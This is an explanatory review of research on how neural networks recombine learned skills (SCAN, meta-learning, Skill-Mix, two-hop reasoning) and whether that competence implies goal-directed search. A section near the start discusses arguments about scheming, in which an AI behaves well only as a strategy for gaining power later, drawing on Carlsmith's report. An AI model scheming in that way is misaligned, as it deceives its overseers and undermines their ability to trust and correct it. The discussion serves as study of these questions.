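# Solving new tasks by recombining learned skills, and whether that requires goal-directed search

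## Recombination, search and consequentialist reasoning: the terms and the question

Recombination means using several learned skills together, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Machine learning researchers usually call this composition. A neural network that can recombine its skills may complete a task that never occurred in its training.

The subject matters to AI safety because some writers argue that a system that can handle unfamiliar situations must be choosing its actions by their predicted effect on some goal. They also argue that a sufficiently capable system will do this in every situation, as one agent with one set of aims. If systems can handle unfamiliar situations by recombining skills, competence alone does not support these conclusions.

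### How a language model acquires skills

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training is the process of adjusting them. A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of one) that might come next. In the first stage of training, developers run a huge body of text through the model and adjust its values so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

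In later stages, developers often train the model on worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers or takes actions such as running a program. A grader scores the results, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes this text as input as it continues, so later steps can use earlier ones.

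A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. For a robot, the situation might be a camera image and the action an arm movement. In modern systems, the policy is usually a trained network. The definition doesn't require a goal, and it covers both a thermostat and a chess program that examines millions of positions before each move.

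### Skills as functions

Here, a skill is a reusable learned ability that turns inputs of one kind into outputs of another, so we can write it as a function f. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use simple skills, each of which is the ability to work out what a given transformation does to a string of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g repeats its first letter. Then f turns "cat" into "tac", and the combination g(f(x)) turns "cat" into "ttac". Doing g first and f second gives "tacc", so a system that combines skills must also apply them in the right order.

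A model may fail a task because it lacks a skill, or because it has every skill the task needs but cannot combine them. Yuan and colleagues built their experiments around this distinction. Their model first learned the individual skills through next-word prediction and was then trained with reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), which examines what later training can draw out of a model, makes the same distinction.

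Compositional generalization is success on combinations of familiar skills that did not occur in training. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes it more loosely, as solving unseen problems "by composing familiar ones" (a harness is the software around a model). This wording leaves open what counts as unseen. If a model has practised g(f(x)) on thousands of strings and is then tested on a new string, the input is new but the combination is not. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses a stricter test, built on 24 string functions, that withholds whole patterns of combination from training. A test item counts as new only if its pattern was absent from both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. That check seems hard to run on ordinary tasks because large models are trained on so much text, which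 is one reason so much of the evidence comes from invented puzzles with strings and numbers.

### Four ways for a task to be new

Imagine a kitchen robot that can fetch an object, open a container, pour from one vessel into another, and heat what is in a vessel. It has used these skills in many short sequences, but never on milk.

Someone tells a robot to fetch the milk, open the carton, pour the milk into the pan and heat the pan. This combination is new, but the instruction specifies every step and their order. The robot has to carry out each step and use its result in the next.

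Now someone asks for the same thing for six guests, in separate cups, with every step listed. Every step and transition is familiar, but the robot has never strung together nearly so many. The length alone makes the job harder. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, a four-step job succeeds about 92% of the time and a twenty-step job about 67%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) complain that researchers often conflate success on longer problems with success on new combinations. They studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree, which let them distinguish problems with more numbers from problems whose solutions had a shape that was absent from training.

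A third order is vaguer. The robot is told that a guest has a sore throat and is asked to bring something soothing. Its four skills are enough, since warm milk would do, but nobody has told it which skills to use or in what order. Finding that out is the selection problem, which grows quickly with the number of steps. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) counts the possible composite tasks as the number of basic skills raised to the power of the number of steps. For the robot, that makes 256 sequences of four steps and more than a million sequences of ten. A system that knows which outputs fit which inputs can ignore the many sequences that make no sense, such as those that involve pouring from a closed carton, but plenty remain. Real tasks are more like the sore throat order than the recipe. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*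 (2026) gives two examples. One is writing a proof, which requires choosing relevant lemmas and putting them in a valid order. The other is an assistant that calls outside software, where the result of one call determines what the next should be.

Finally, someone asks the robot for whipped cream. No sequence of fetching, opening, pouring and heating will whip cream, so the task needs a new primitive, an operation that no combination of its existing skills supplies. Whether a task needs one depends on how finely we divide the skills. If the robot's skills were single joint movements, whipping would be another combination of them, but the robot would have to find it among far more possible combinations. So a claim that a system "only recombines" means little until we know what its basic skills are.

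Published work uses different categories. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of mathematics problems for language models, distinguishes exploratory, compositional and transformative generalization, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. Its exploratory problems scale up a known method, for example from counting rectangles in an octagon to counting them in a twelve-sided figure, which is close to the order for six guests. Its compositional problems require the solver to fuse separately learned methods without being told which ones, so they resemble the sore throat more than the recipe. Its transformative problems call for an unfamiliar approach, such as deliberately counting too many arrangements and then subtracting the bad ones. Such an approach might require a new primitive, or it might equally require an unusual choice among operations the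 model already has, and the "transformative" category covers both. Two papers on "compositional generalization" can therefore measure rather different things.

### Search, and what can stand in for it

A world state describes the environment at one moment, for example milk in the fridge, carton closed, pan empty, stove off. Search over world states means using a model of what actions do to predict the states that candidate actions lead to, and choosing actions by how well those states meet a goal. A robot that handled the sore throat by search would predict that tipping the closed carton leaves the pan empty, that opening it and then tipping it puts milk in the pan, and that heating the pan then gives warm milk. It would choose the sequence that ends with a warm drink in front of the guest. It could also search backwards from the warm drink, working out at each stage what would have to come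 before.

A robot could produce the same behaviour using only heuristics, which are learned rules that map features of a situation to a response without predicting outcomes. One such rule would be "if someone has a sore throat, warm some milk". On an ordinary day, an onlooker could not tell this robot from one that searches. If the stove breaks, the robot that searches will predict that the milk will stay cold and try something else, provided its model includes the fault. The robot that uses heuristics will put the pan on the broken stove unless it also has a rule for broken stoves. With enough rules, its behaviour can be hard to distinguish from that of a robot that predicts outcomes.

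There are intermediate cases. A network has learned lookahead if training, rather than explicit programming, has led it to represent future steps and use them to choose the present one. This lookahead may reach only a few steps ahead and only in one kind of task, as when the robot clears a space for the cup because its network already represents the later pouring. General-purpose search is much stronger. It takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it, so the process that plans how to warm the milk would also plan how to clean the floor if given that goal.

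General-purpose search can work on constraints and sub-problems instead of stepping through possible futures one at a time. A person planning a trip to the shops, for example, typically finds a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever she will be at that hour, and leaves the route for later. This flexibility makes search hard to identify inside a network. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to recognise search in a trained system, starts from the idea of an objective that the system represents explicitly, but acknowledges that the broader class of computation that raises concern is hard to define. A network may still be planning in some other way even if an investigator finds nothing in it like a chess program's move-by-move search.

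### Consequentialist reasoning, and what "unified" adds

Consequentialist reasoning is choosing an action because it is predicted to bring about a preferred outcome. Here the term describes how a system selects its actions and is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a reference article on AI alignment, counts a chess program that searches ahead as a consequentialist over a narrow domain. It points out that people follow chains of events from one domain into another, such as from winning a game to winning a tournament, receiving prize money, renting a car and buying milk at the supermarket.

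The same article uses the term "pseudoconsequentialism" for systems that behave roughly as if they chose actions by their outcomes but make no forecasts. For example, a network trained by reinforcement learning to play the video game Pong may simply repeat policies that won in the past. Training selected those policies for their consequences, but the network need not consider consequences when it plays. So we can't conclude that a model reasons about results just because developers reward it for them.

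A unified consequentialist is a system in which consequentialist reasoning towards one stable set of goals governs behaviour in all contexts. A kitchen robot that brilliantly planned a dinner for one family and a funeral lunch for the next, with no goal of its own common to both, would be a consequentialist on each occasion but not a unified one. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a written dialogue, one participant distinguishes a system that pursues a fixed goal across all contexts from a system that can pursue goals capably, but where the context determines which goal, if any, it pursues. He thinks that high capability implies the second kind of system but not the first, and that a fixed goal is far more obviously dangerous. The other participant replies that goals which shift with context are unstable and would not survive the system's own reflection on them.

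### The claim and the reply

The argument at issue has three steps. First, capable systems handle situations they did not meet in training. Second, handling such situations requires general means-ends reasoning, the ability to work out how to achieve a given goal and to revise the plan when something goes wrong. Third, capable systems are therefore unified consequentialists.

*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk from AI, takes something close to the first two steps. It argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". On this view, a system can complete long tasks in a large and surprising world only if it has general skill at getting round obstacles and a disposition to keep pursuing its objective. The chess program Stockfish illustrates both, since it finds another plan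 when its first is blocked and keeps trying to win whatever the opponent does. The essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* makes much the same argument about wanting "in the behaviorist sense", in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Neither argument, as stated, fully establishes the conclusion, because a system that persistently pursues a target during one task could have a different target in the next, and several kinds of internal machinery could produce that persistence.

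The reply is that recombination may be enough. A system with a large stock of skills and a learned ability to choose among them might handle a great many new situations with no search over world states, or with a little search inside particular skills. Its competence would not come from one set of goals. This is easiest to believe in the case of the robot with the recipe. It is harder to believe in the sore throat case, because something has to choose the combination, and hardest in the whipped cream case.

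The answer matters for scheming, in which an AI behaves well only as a strategy for gaining power later. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that a schemer must behave well because it calculates that doing so serves its longer-term goals, and must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. A model might earn much of its reward in training through habits and local rules of thumb, which don't involve that calculation. He concludes that scheming will often require more goal-directedness than the training tasks do. If competence in new situations already makes a system a unified consequentialist, every very capable model meets this extra requirement and is a candidate for scheming. If recombination explains the competence, someone who suspects a model of scheming needs further evidence that it has long-term goals and reasons from them. Relying on recombination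 would not make the model safe, though, since Carlsmith notes that humans act largely on local habits and impulses and still seek power.

The dispute is about three questions. Can a trained system combine its skills in arrangements it has never practised? When nobody supplies the arrangement, does the system choose one using a heuristic, some learned lookahead, or a general search for whatever achieves the goal? And does the resulting system act as one agent, with the same goals across situations?

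## When the instruction spells out the combination

The easiest kind of new task is a recipe, where the kitchen robot has nothing to choose. The robot can succeed without predicting any world states, as long as it can apply familiar skills in an arrangement it didn't see in training. For decades, many researchers doubted that neural networks could do even this.

### The 1988 challenge

The doubt took its classic form in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two accounts of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. On the account they called Classical, thinking is like running an ordinary computer program. It operates on symbols, which combine into larger expressions whose meaning depends on their parts. On the connectionist account, thinking is the activity of a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, and the network doesn't store or operate on structured expressions.

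Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from systematicity, the way mental abilities come in related groups. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. A Classical system has to be like this because it builds both thoughts from the same symbols with the same rule. But someone could train a network that handles the first sentence and fails on the second, so connectionists need some further explanation of why people who can think one of these thoughts can always think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might run a Classical system, much as a chip runs a program, but then the Classical theory would describe the thinking and the network would describe only the hardware.

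This concession made the challenge hard to settle. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that quite a few models had appeared in reply. It was generally unclear whether any of them explained systematicity without building a Classical system out of units.

The question of goal-directed search doesn't depend much on which side was right about this, because a network that applies rules to symbols internally is still recombining skills, and applying a rule isn't searching. Researchers can measure one part of the challenge, namely whether a network that has learned "run", "run twice" and "jump" can carry out "jump twice".

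### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned that example into a data set called SCAN. It pairs each of 20,910 commands in simplified English with the one correct sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words, and the sequences use six actions.

In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", "after" means that the second half is carried out first. "Walk around left" means turning left and then walking, four times. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. The answer is therefore LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. Words such as "after" and "twice" are functions in the sense used earlier. "Twice", for example, repeats whatever sequence its argument produces. A learner that has all these functions can carry out any command in the set without considering where a jump would land.

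Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and were then standard for machine translation. They tried 180 configurations and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

Tested on a random fifth of the commands that had been withheld from training, the best network answered 99.8% correctly. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave 93% accuracy on new ones, while 2% gave 54% and 1% (about 210 commands) gave roughly 5%. However, the new commands were mostly new pairings of two familiar halves. Even when the network trained on 2% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred in training, about eight times on average.

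The new-word test was much harder. In training, "jump" appeared only as a command on its own, while the other verbs appeared in every kind of command. The best network then got 1.2% of the composed "jump" commands right. When "turn left" was instead the command that appeared only on its own, the best score was 90.3%. The difference seems to arise because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it alongside other actions, whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump".

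The network's internal representations fit this explanation. Its vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but its vector for "jump" was not close to that of any other command. Adding composed "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy only gradually, to 38.3% with eight of them, 77.8% with sixteen and 88.4% with thirty-two. A learner that understood how "twice" works with every other verb should have needed far fewer examples.

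In the length test, the networks trained on answers of up to 22 actions and were tested on answers of 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. Giving it the correct answer length raised this to 60.2%, so some of its errors came from stopping too early. The test also doesn't separate errors that build up over a long answer from errors caused by new combinations.

The new-word problem also appeared in a small translation experiment. A network trained on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" and its French translation could translate only one of eight simple variants, such as "he is not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", an adjective that had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

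Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) soon found, in *Jump to better conclusions*, that SCAN doesn't always test the kind of generalization it was designed for. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes a later network that reached 69.2% on the "jump" test and 56.7% on a test that withheld "around right". Guessing would get almost nothing right, so the network had learned something general, but a network that had learned the correct rules should have scored 100%.

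Two larger benchmarks are closer to natural language. In COGS, a model must translate an English sentence into its logical form. The benchmark tests 21 kinds of generalization, most of which involve using a noun or verb in a new way after a single example. In CFQ, from Keysers and colleagues, a model must turn a question into a database query that would answer it. The hardest splits keep the basic elements the same in training and testing but make their combinations as different as possible. Standard networks did very well on random splits but averaged below 20% on the hardest ones.

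### Training on words that change their meaning

In the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to generalize if it practised on many small learning problems with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and called the method meta-learning for compositionality.

In each training episode, a program generates a small language in which four words each stand for one coloured circle and three words act as functions. The network receives study examples in this language, followed by an instruction that isn't among them, and has to produce the right circles.

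In the language later used for testing, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. The instruction "wif blicket dax kiki lug" combines "blicket" and "kiki". "Blicket" gives green red green, then "kiki" moves the blue to the front, so the answer is blue green red green.

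In the next episode, the program reassigns the meanings, so "dax" might now be a function. A network that had stored "dax is red" in its weights would get this episode wrong. Inferring the meanings from the study examples and applying them to the new instruction works consistently across the 100,000 episodes. After training, the researchers froze the network's weights, so it could learn a new language only from that language's study examples. The network was a small transformer, the general design behind current language models, with about 1.4 million adjustable values and no added components for handling symbols.

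Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people. Their answers followed the rules exactly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. The most systematic of the trained networks got every item right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers sampled from its possible answers instead, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer ones. The same transformer, trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples, got nothing right in any of ten runs.

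The close match with human accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because during training the researchers replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake in about 20% of cases. They chose that proportion to match people's error rate. The perfect score is better evidence of an ability to recombine, though it comes from the best run.

They also applied the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of existing words, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. The table gives the accuracy of the same kind of transformer with and without this training.

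| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN, "jump" seen only on its own | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" withheld | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" withheld | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, new words and new uses of words | 93.9% | 99.1% |

The method got every item wrong on SCAN's length test and on three kinds of COGS sentence with new and more complex structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that it works when a new episode resembles the practised episodes, even if the question inside the episode is unlike its study examples. So the training extends the range of combinations a network can handle, but that range is still limited and depends on what the network practised.

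Other researchers have found a similar ability with different materials. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained in this way handled colour and animal combinations missing from its study examples. Like people, it also did better when practice came in blocks than when it was mixed.

Large language models can now solve SCAN another way, when a prompt leads them to break each command into smaller parts. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-3 prompted this way, with 14 worked examples, solved at least 99% of commands on every SCAN split, including the length split. With ordinary written reasoning, it solved only 16%. A year later, after preliminary tests, Lake and Baroni still called systematicity a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4.

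### Scale and coverage

Meta-learning relies on a special training programme. Getting the same effect from enough ordinary training would matter more in practice, but some early evidence was discouraging. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues on turning sentences into formal representations of their meaning. As fine-tuned language models got larger, their performance on new combinations generally stayed flat or fell. Models that were given examples in the prompt, rather than fine-tuned, improved with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

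Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got a much more favourable result in a setting that they could control completely. They invented families of tasks built from a stock of M modules, where each task uses up to K of them. In the main family, a module is a grid of numbers, Θ, and a task transforms its input x by the formula

y = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

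where the z's say how strongly each chosen module counts, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and Ω is a final step that all tasks share. With 16 modules, three per task and six possible strengths for each, this makes 120,960 tasks. They trained plain networks on some of the tasks, told them each time which modules were in play, and tested them on the rest.

Performance on the withheld tasks improved as the researchers increased the number of tasks and the size of the network. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The form of the task description made little difference, as long as the description was complete. Networks could generalize from an instruction in words, a scrambled code or a few examples, though some of these forms required a larger network.

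This result isn't obvious, because a larger network also has more room to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues point out that memorizing every task takes capacity that grows exponentially with the number of modules per task. They prove that a network can compute the general rule using a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. As the family of tasks grows, the general solution therefore becomes much simpler than memorizing. They haven't proved that training will find the general solution, but in their experiments it often did.

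The result applies to the recipe only with caution, because the modules in this formula are added together. None of them takes another's output as its input, so their order makes no difference. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks where a network has to act well in a grid world under new mixtures of rewards. All these tasks were artificial, because measuring how well training covers the possible combinations requires knowing what they are.

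Scale helped only if every module appeared somewhere in training and the modules were connected. Suppose the kitchen robot always practised fetching with opening, and pouring with heating, but never combined a skill from one pair with a skill from the other. Its experience would then fit several different rules for how fetching and pouring go together, and it would have no way to determine which was right. Redhardt and colleagues prove that this ambiguity exists for their main family of tasks, whatever kind of network is used. Performance also fell when a few modules were rare in training, but not when a few were very common. The "jump" failure fits the need for connected modules, because the word appeared thousands of times in training but never in combination with anything else.

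Experiments with images gave similar results. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data separately from its diversity. They found that training on more varied combinations of visual concepts led models to generalize to new combinations, while more data alone did not. With enough variety, the models represented a scene as a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. DINO and CLIP, two widely used vision models, scored better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests they only partly have this structure.

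*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) shows that a model that assigns each component its own value and adds the values up cannot learn whether two components are the same. Suppose it should answer 1 for red–red and blue–blue, and 0 for red–blue and blue–red. The first two cases together use the same components as the last two, so the model's answers must add up to the same total for both sets of cases, but the correct totals are 2 and 0. Networks with nonlinear steps can escape this restriction, but it shows why coverage that is enough for one kind of combination may be useless for another.

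Networks that succeed contain something like this separation of parts. Redhardt and colleagues could identify which modules a task contained by applying a simple linear formula to the internal activity of networks that generalized well. In networks that failed, this information faded in the deeper layers, even when the researchers had supplied it directly at the input. They then asked four image generators for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of scene whose ingredients the researchers could identify from the internal activity. This is a correlation, and it explained about half to three-quarters of the variation in success, depending on the generator.

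### Why most combinations never occur in training

Even a huge training set leaves out most combinations of skills. From 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion possible sets of four (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 ÷ 24), or about 994 billion sequences of four if order matters. There are over 8 trillion sets of five. Ten billion documents that each used exactly four skills could cover at most a quarter of the sets of four. In practice they would cover far fewer, because people keep writing about the same few combinations.

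Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that scaling should make language models competent at combinations of skills they haven't seen. They start from the scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error in predicting text falls predictably as developers add parameters and data. In their simplified picture of text, each piece uses a few skills drawn at random from a long list and comes with questions that only someone with those skills could answer. They assume that the model's avoidable prediction error shows up as wrong answers to these questions.

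To illustrate the main step, suppose a model goes wrong on 10% of text pieces and a larger model goes wrong on 5%. If the pieces are joined at random in pairs, a pair goes wrong only if at least one of its halves does, so the larger model fails on at most 10% of the pairs. Each pair requires twice as many skills as a single piece. The larger model is therefore about as good at these bigger combinations as the smaller model was at the original ones, and because the pairing was random, almost none of the bigger combinations occurred in training. Arora and Goyal use results about random graphs to infer from these averages that the model is competent at most individual skills and most sets of skills.

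The result depends on assuming that text draws its skills at random. Real text doesn't, and a model might do worst on exactly the combinations that people rarely write about. The averages are also compatible with complete failure on some sets of skills. Nor does the result establish recombination in the sense of g(f(x)), where the output of one skill becomes the input of the next. Joining two pieces of text creates a task that needs both groups of skills, but a model could handle each half separately.

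Arora, Goyal and several colleagues turned the idea into a test called Skill-Mix. The tester randomly picks a topic and a few skills from a list of about a hundred, such as using a metaphor or making a particular kind of logical argument. The model must write a very short text on the topic using all of those skills. With a hundred skills and a hundred topics, there are about 7.5 billion ways to combine five skills with a topic, so most combinations are unlikely to have a counterpart in the training data. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while small models struggled with three. Language models graded the texts, and people checked samples. Showing five skills within a few sentences requires more coordination than Arora and Goyal's joined pieces do, but the skills still don't form a chain in which each works on the result of the one before.

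*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports that small models can improve at this with practice. The researchers had GPT-4 write texts that combined two or three skills and fine-tuned models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on them. The models then got better at combining four and five skills, which they had never practised, and at using skills that the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning. Like the networks that practised on changing word meanings, they seem to have learned something about combining that carried over to new material. However, the held-out skills were new only to the fine-tuning, because the models had already been trained on a large part of the internet, which includes examples of skills such as metaphor.

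The choice of combinations to practise also matters. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, describe training data in which single skills are plentiful but complex combinations follow a power law, with a few common and the rest very rare. They labelled existing instructions with the skills involved, recorded which skills tend to occur together, and arranged the skills in a tree. A language model then wrote 4,000 training examples for combinations that drew on different branches of the tree but still made sense.

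They compared this with pairing skills at random, using WildBench, a set of complex instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions scored 34.2 at the start, 36.3 with the chosen combinations and 30.8 with random ones. For a Qwen model of similar size, the scores were 45.4, 45.7 and 39.6. The chosen combinations were clearly better than random ones, but only slightly better than leaving the models alone. The gains were much larger for models without earlier instruction training, but those models were also learning how to answer requests at all, so their scores are weaker evidence about combining skills.

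### Skills shown only in the prompt

In the experiments on large models so far, the models had already learned the individual skills in training. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* makes the task harder by introducing both the skills and their combination in the prompt. An asterisk before two words means that each should become its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means that they should swap places, so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". For "* Rich Humble #", the model has to do both and answer "Proud Poor". The models could already find opposites and reorder words, but they had to learn from the prompt which symbol stood for which operation, and that two symbols call for two operations.

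The researchers tested twelve open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, on nine combined tasks of this kind. Each prompt mixed examples of the two simple tasks with up to ten examples of the combined task, in random order. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks generally made the models worse. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple task rose from two to thirty.

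When the models answered wrongly, they often carried out only one of the two operations, for example giving the opposites but leaving the words in place. They made this particular mistake more often when the prompt contained more examples of finding opposites. The models were apparently matching the question to one group of examples in the prompt, and were more likely to choose a larger group. The match depended mostly on the symbols. When the researchers replaced the symbols in the combined examples with unrelated ones, adding simple examples made almost no difference. Inside one of the models, the activity for combined questions was about as similar to the activity for simple questions as it was to that for other combined questions, so the model seems not to have distinguished the two kinds of question.

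Writing out the intermediate result didn't reliably fix this. For "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. In the second step it should only have swapped the words, but it also took their opposites again and ended with "Respect Grow". It could perform both operations but didn't keep each one to its own step.

The researchers therefore labelled the steps. They rewrote every simple example as a combined example with gaps, so that an example of swapping had question marks at step 1, the original words at step 2 and the swapped words at step 3. The labels showed the model where each skill belonged in the sequence. With 30 examples of each simple task and two of the combined task, a Llama model with 65 billion parameters scored 63.4% without written steps, 64.0% with them and 75.7% with labelled steps. The mixture-of-experts version of Mistral, which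 sends each token through only some of its parts, scored 71.2%, 77.6% and 87.5% under the same three conditions. The smallest Llama 2 model did slightly worse with labelled steps than with no steps, perhaps because it couldn't learn the skills from the examples.

A calculation in the same paper suggests why labels should help. If a learner treats the whole combination as a single unknown task, the number of examples it needs grows with T × ln H, where T is the number of steps and H is the number of candidate skills for each step. If it knows which examples belong to which step, the number grows with ln H + ln T. For ten steps and 1,000 candidate skills, these expressions come to about 69 and 9, before multiplying by factors that depend on the acceptable error and uncertainty. The saving comes from learning each step separately, which is the main attraction of recombination in general.

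The researchers didn't have the resources to test models as strong as GPT-5, and one of their results suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3's score rose from 77.2% to 92.2% with ordinary written steps, and the labels brought no further gain.

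## Carrying out a combination: in one pass, in written steps, and across several model calls

In the prompt experiments, models that could perform both operations still mixed up which one belonged at which step. Passing the result of one skill to the next is another problem. An example is the question "Where was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" One skill, f, maps a book to its author, here John Boyne, and another, g, maps a person to their birthplace, here Dublin. The answer is g(f(x)), where x is the book. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the intermediate result, John Boyne, the bridge. A language model can find the bridge internally and answer immediately, or it can write the bridge down before answering. A program can also pass the bridge from one model call to another.

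### In one pass

A language model produces each token in one pass through a stack of layers. It represents every token of its input as a list of numbers, and each layer updates those lists, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To answer "Dublin" in one pass, the model has to form a representation of Boyne early enough for the remaining layers to use it to look up his birthplace.

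Models often fail to answer a two-part question in one pass even when they can answer each part separately. The compositionality gap is the share of wrong answers to the combined question among cases where the model answers every part correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, one of which asks for the birth year of a book's author. The models saw ten examples in the prompt and had to answer without written reasoning. The gap was 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 39% for one with 405 billion, but it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion.

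*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a smaller test, using 20 chains of facts, on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Between them, the models missed only one of the 120 single-hop questions, but each correctly answered only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions, depending on the model and the wording. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

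Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't necessarily help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which seven short sentences give three people's birth years, link three more people to those years by saying who was born in the same year as whom, and ask for the birth year of one of the linked people. Guessing gets a third right. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half right, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first. The other designs in the study did no better than guessing. Leading developers train on far more text, so the result is stronger evidence that the ability appears late in training than that the best models lack it.

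A model that answers correctly may or may not have gone through the bridge. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on lists of paired items whose link was never stated. After twenty examples, the model completed new pairs with high accuracy, and its internal activity pointed to the bridge before the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick found more mixed results in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at a given layer into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it often gave the right year with no sign of the director at any layer.

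The model seems to have gone directly from film to year. Direct processing was most common in tasks where roughly the same shift in the model's numbers leads from any input to its answer. Accuracy was only weakly related to how strongly the bridge showed up. The logit lens can miss information that a network stores in another form, but a second method gave similar results.

A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of recombination, especially if the answer often occurs near the subject in the training text. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might say "United States" only because her name so often appears near those words. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose subject and answer might have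 occurred together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one from their original training.

### Why the second hop fails

That last result suggests that how a model learned a fact affects whether it can use the fact in a combination. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to find out how. Their invented world has 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another. The training data included every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-hop combinations that used only 95% of the facts, so the other 5% never appeared in a combination.

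After long training, the network perfectly answered new combinations of two facts that it had practised combining. It also improved on questions whose first fact was isolated, but it stayed near chance when the second fact was isolated, however long it trained.

The researchers took the network's internal representation of a bridge in one question and replaced it with a representation of the same entity from a different context. As training went on, the network gave the right answer more and more often despite the swap, so its lower layers were forming much the same representation of an entity wherever the entity came up. The failure came from the upper layers. When the network answers a single-hop question, the lower layers look up the fact and the upper layers only turn the result into output, so the upper layers aren't trained to look up an isolated fact. In the Boyne example, the network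 can get from his name in the text to Dublin, but only in its lower layers. By the time it has worked out from the title that the author is Boyne, the pass has moved beyond the layers that could supply his birthplace.

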